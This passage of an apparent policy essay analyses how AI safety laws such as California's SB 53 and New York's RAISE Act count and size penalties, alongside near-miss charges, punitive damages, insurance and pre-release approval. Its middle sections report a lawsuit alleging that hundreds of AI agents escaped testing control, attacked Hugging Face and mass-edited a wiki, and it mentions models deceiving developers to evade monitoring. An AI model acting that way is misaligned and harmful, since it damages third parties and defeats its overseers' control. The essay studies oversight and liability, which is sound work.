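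A large developer has annual revenue above $500 million. For a firm just over that line, $1 million is 0.2% of revenue, compared with the EU AI Act's ceiling of 3% of turnover for providers of general-purpose models. A loss that just meets the property threshold would be about twice that firm's annual revenue, so the firm might be unable to pay for even the smallest catastrophe the law describes.

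The developer also writes the framework it must follow, which affects how many violations are possible. A promise to run a particular test every month creates 12 chances a year to break it, while a promise to test "regularly" creates hardly any. Fining each broken promise therefore gives a developer some reason to promise less, although customers and investors may expect more.

New York's RAISE Act uses the same definition of catastrophic risk. Its maximum penalties are $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, down from $10 million and $30 million before the amendment, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Enforcement starts in January 2027. Ten violations could cost a developer up to $28 million in New York and up to $10 million in California. Unlike a cap, New York's schedule makes later violations more expensive than the first, if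 a court counts them separately.

California's legislature also narrowed what developers have to report. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), late amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, dropped independent audits that would have started in 2030, and limited some categories of critical safety incident to incidents that cause harm. As a result, the theft of a frontier model's weights does not by itself count as a critical safety incident if nobody is hurt. A loss of control that injures no one doesn't count either, unless the model deceived its developer to get around controls or monitoring in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk. SB 53 therefore requires few reports of near misses, which are failures that could have led to a catastrophe but did not.

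### A thousand small harms from one fault

The phrase "single incident" does not settle the old question of how to count failures. Suppose one faulty update causes a developer's agents to harm 1,000 victims separately. The table shows whether the total would meet SB 53's definition.

| Harm to 1,000 victims | If the fault is one incident | If each harm is an incident |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupervised agents steal $1.2 million of property from each | Yes ($1.2 billion) | No ($1.2 million each) |
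| Unsupervised agents steal $100,000 of property from each | No ($100 million) | No ($100,000 each) |
| A chatbot encourages each to self-harm, and all are seriously injured | Probably not | Probably not |

In the first row, the answer depends entirely on how a court groups the thefts. They would count as one under both the cause test from insurance and OSHA's single-fix test. The chatbot's replies would probably fall outside the definition however a court grouped them. The 1,000 serious injuries are 20 times the threshold, but encouraging self-harm is not one of the three kinds of conduct listed.

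Treating the thefts as one incident seems the better reading, because a shared fault can cause many modest losses at once, and this is one of the more likely ways for AI to do $1 billion of damage. If each loss counted as a separate incident, a developer could leave that possibility out of its framework.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, an online platform for sharing AI models. On November 16, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over this and other incidents. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on California's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law. The caption does not cite SB 53.

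The state wants a court to end the alleged nuisance and prohibit the practices behind it. It also wants OpenAI to restore money that people and organizations lost (Smalley, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, 2026). The state also seeks disgorgement, which means giving up gains from unlawful conduct (Headwaters Wire, *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites*, 2026). It asks for a civil penalty of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation it proves at trial.

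The complaint allows violations to be counted in several ways. It describes one attack by hundreds of agents over about two and a half days. It also alleges that OpenAI told Bonta's office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. EconoTimes' *California Seeks Injunction Over Alleged OpenAI Agent Breaches* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used a message board and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, carrying out about 17,600 actions. The next table applies the $2,500 penalty to each count. The complaint names two OpenAI entities, so the last column assumes that both are liable.

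| Unit of violation | Count | One defendant | Both defendants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on Hugging Face | 1 | $2,500 | $5,000 |
| Loss of control during testing | 80 | $200,000 | $400,000 |
| Agent that took part in the attack | 700 | $1.75 million | $3.5 million |
| Agent that used the message board | 1,200 | $3 million | $6 million |
| Action during the attack | 17,600 | $44 million | $88 million |

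Other allegations could add to these totals. According to EconoTimes, the complaint also alleges that agents made about 17,000 edits to the site DseWiki, which would add $42.5 million per defendant if each edit were a violation. The state also accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its safeguards, so it could try to count the people who saw those statements, as New Mexico did with Meta.

A developer's reason to be careful would depend on what courts counted. If courts counted agents, developers would have a reason to run fewer at once. If courts counted actions, stopping an attack quickly would matter most. Assuming the actions in this attack came at a steady pace, ending it after a day would have cut the count by 60%. If courts counted attacks, stopping one quickly would not reduce the penalty. But even the largest total in the table may matter less to OpenAI than an order that changed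 how it tests its models.

The case meets only some of the five premises. The losses of control recurred, and OpenAI survived them and could probably pay any penalty in the table. But the losses of control were harder to count. The state alleges that OpenAI refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about, and says the known attacks may be "the tip of the iceberg". OpenAI also could only count the losses of control it noticed, and by its own account it learned of the Hugging Face attack from Hugging Face, days later.

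The failures also clustered where checks were weak. The complaint alleges that OpenAI deliberately leaves out or removes safeguards when it experiments with its models, and that its monitoring missed or ignored signs of trouble for weeks. No random sample of customers' conversations, however large, would have contained any of these failures.

An OpenAI spokesperson said the suit appears to single the company out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. OpenAI also says it has published a technical report, commissioned an independent one and notified the affected organizations. No court has ruled on the allegations. If the suit succeeds largely because of what OpenAI disclosed, other developers may decide to disclose less.

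### Penalties for near misses

Charging a firm for near misses, while it can still pay, is one way to deal with its limited assets. Suppose one loss of control in 10,000 would lead to $100 billion of harm. The expected harm from each loss of control is then $10 million, and a developer charged that amount would pay $800 million for 80 of them. A developer with $10 billion could afford that and would have a strong reason to prevent the next one. Such charges restore most of what makes per-instance penalties work, since near misses happen often enough to count and the firm survives them.

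However, nobody knows how often a near miss becomes a catastrophe. If one in a million does, the charge should be $100,000 per near miss, or $8 million for all 80. A regulator would have to choose a rate with very little evidence, and could easily be wrong by a factor of 100.

A more serious problem is that developers discover most near misses themselves, so heavy penalties for them would discourage developers from looking. The United States runs a confidential aviation reporting program that gives pilots some protection from penalties when they report their own mistakes, because regulators value the information more than the fines.

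Regulators could address this with the discount for self-reporting described earlier. If a hidden near miss has a 10% chance of discovery, a developer will pay $10 million to report it only if the penalty for hiding it is at least $100 million. A developer with $10 billion could afford that. But if one near miss in 1,000 would escalate, the figures rise to $1 billion for hiding one and $100 million for reporting one. A developer that hid ten and was caught each time would have nothing left, so further penalties would not deter it. Smaller charges are therefore more practical than ones that match the full expected harm, even though they deter less. Outsiders can also report incidents, since a victim has no reason to hide an attack.

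### Punitive damages for uninsurable risk

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil proposed another way to make developers pay before a catastrophe happens. Some catastrophes would be too large for any developer or insurer to pay for, so courts would charge for that risk when the same kind of AI system causes a smaller harm that somebody can sue over. The developer would pay compensation for the smaller harm plus punitive damages based on the catastrophe it had risked, even if it had not acted maliciously or recklessly.

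Suppose releasing a model carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of $1 trillion in harm, an expected harm of $100 million. If there is a 1 in 5 chance that the model first causes a smaller harm of the same kind that reaches court, the punitive damages in that case should be $500 million. This applies the usual multiplier, one divided by the chance of reaching court, to a harm that has not happened.

American constitutional law is a serious obstacle to Weil's proposal. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would satisfy due process. If the smaller harm in the example came to $1 million, the punitive damages would be 500 times as large. The court has sometimes compared punitive damages with the harm the conduct could have done, which would help the proposal. But in 2007 it held that a jury may not use punitive damages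 to punish a defendant for harm to people outside the case, who would include almost everyone hurt by a catastrophe.

A legislature could avoid part of this problem by creating a separate charge for the risk, payable to the state and set by a published formula. Developers would know the price in advance, and the plaintiff would not collect $500 million for a $1 million injury. The formula would still need an estimate of the chance of catastrophe, but a rough estimate may be better than none, since without a charge developers pay nothing for the risk of harm beyond what their assets could cover. The plan would not cover a catastrophe that happens without a smaller case first.

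### Compulsory insurance

Insurance can increase the money available to pay for harm a developer causes. In the earlier example, the developer with $10 billion would not spend $300 million a year to halve a 1% risk of $100 billion in harm. If the law required full cover and the insurer charged exactly the expected loss, the premium would be $1 billion a year. Halving the risk would reduce the premium by $500 million, which is more than the $300 million cost. If the law required cover for only $40 billion, halving the risk would reduce the premium by $200 million and the developer's own expected loss by $50 million. The total saving of $250 million would be $50 million less than the cost.

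Shavell showed that this works only if the insurer can observe how careful the firm is. If it can't, the premium stays at $1 billion whether or not the developer pays for the safety measure. Without insurance, the developer would have saved at least $50 million by paying for it, so a badly informed insurer weakens the developer's incentive compared with having no insurance. An insurer would need access to tests, incident records and perhaps the models themselves, which developers don't readily share.

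Insurers would also probably decline to sell such a policy. They set prices from past losses, and there are none of this kind. A fault shared by every copy of a model could produce claims from thousands of customers at once, and no insurer can spread that risk. Verisk's optional clauses already let insurers exclude generative AI from ordinary liability policies.

The American nuclear insurance scheme is a partial solution. Reactor operators must buy private insurance up to a set amount, and after a large accident they all contribute to a shared fund. A similar fund for AI would give each developer a reason to care about its competitors' safety, and developers probably understand the risks better than an insurer does. But the nuclear scheme also limits operators' total liability. Any such limit for AI would recreate the original problem, because developers would have no financial reason to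 prevent losses above it.

### Approval before deployment

A regulator could instead require developers to get permission before releasing a model. This requirement would not depend on the developer having enough money to pay for a catastrophe, because the regulator would try to prevent one. Losing permission would also cost a large developer far more than $1 million.

Yet approval before release would not have stopped the attack on Hugging Face, since the agents were running on experimental models during testing. Requiring approval might even have lengthened the dangerous period before release, because a developer waiting for permission keeps its strongest models in-house, where fewer outsiders can see them.

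One response is to require approval earlier, before risky tests or extensive internal use. SB 53 already requires a large developer's framework to address catastrophic risk from internal use. The developer must also send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of its assessments, by default every three months, but it can continue its work without the office's approval.

Approval also needs a standard of proof that developers can meet. Few could collect enough failure-free conversations before a release to show that a model fails less than once in a billion. The regulator could more realistically ask about testing conditions, such as whether agents can reach outside systems and how quickly staff can stop them. Inspectors can check these directly, much as OSHA inspectors look for a guardrail instead of waiting for falls. Passing would not prove that the model is safe, and a mistaken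 refusal would delay useful work, so the regulator would have to weigh both kinds of error.

New York will come closest to requiring permission. From January 2027, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. The statement covers the company's names, offices, owners and contacts, but does not assess its models. The penalty for operating without one is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 for a full year, plus any fees the developer owes.
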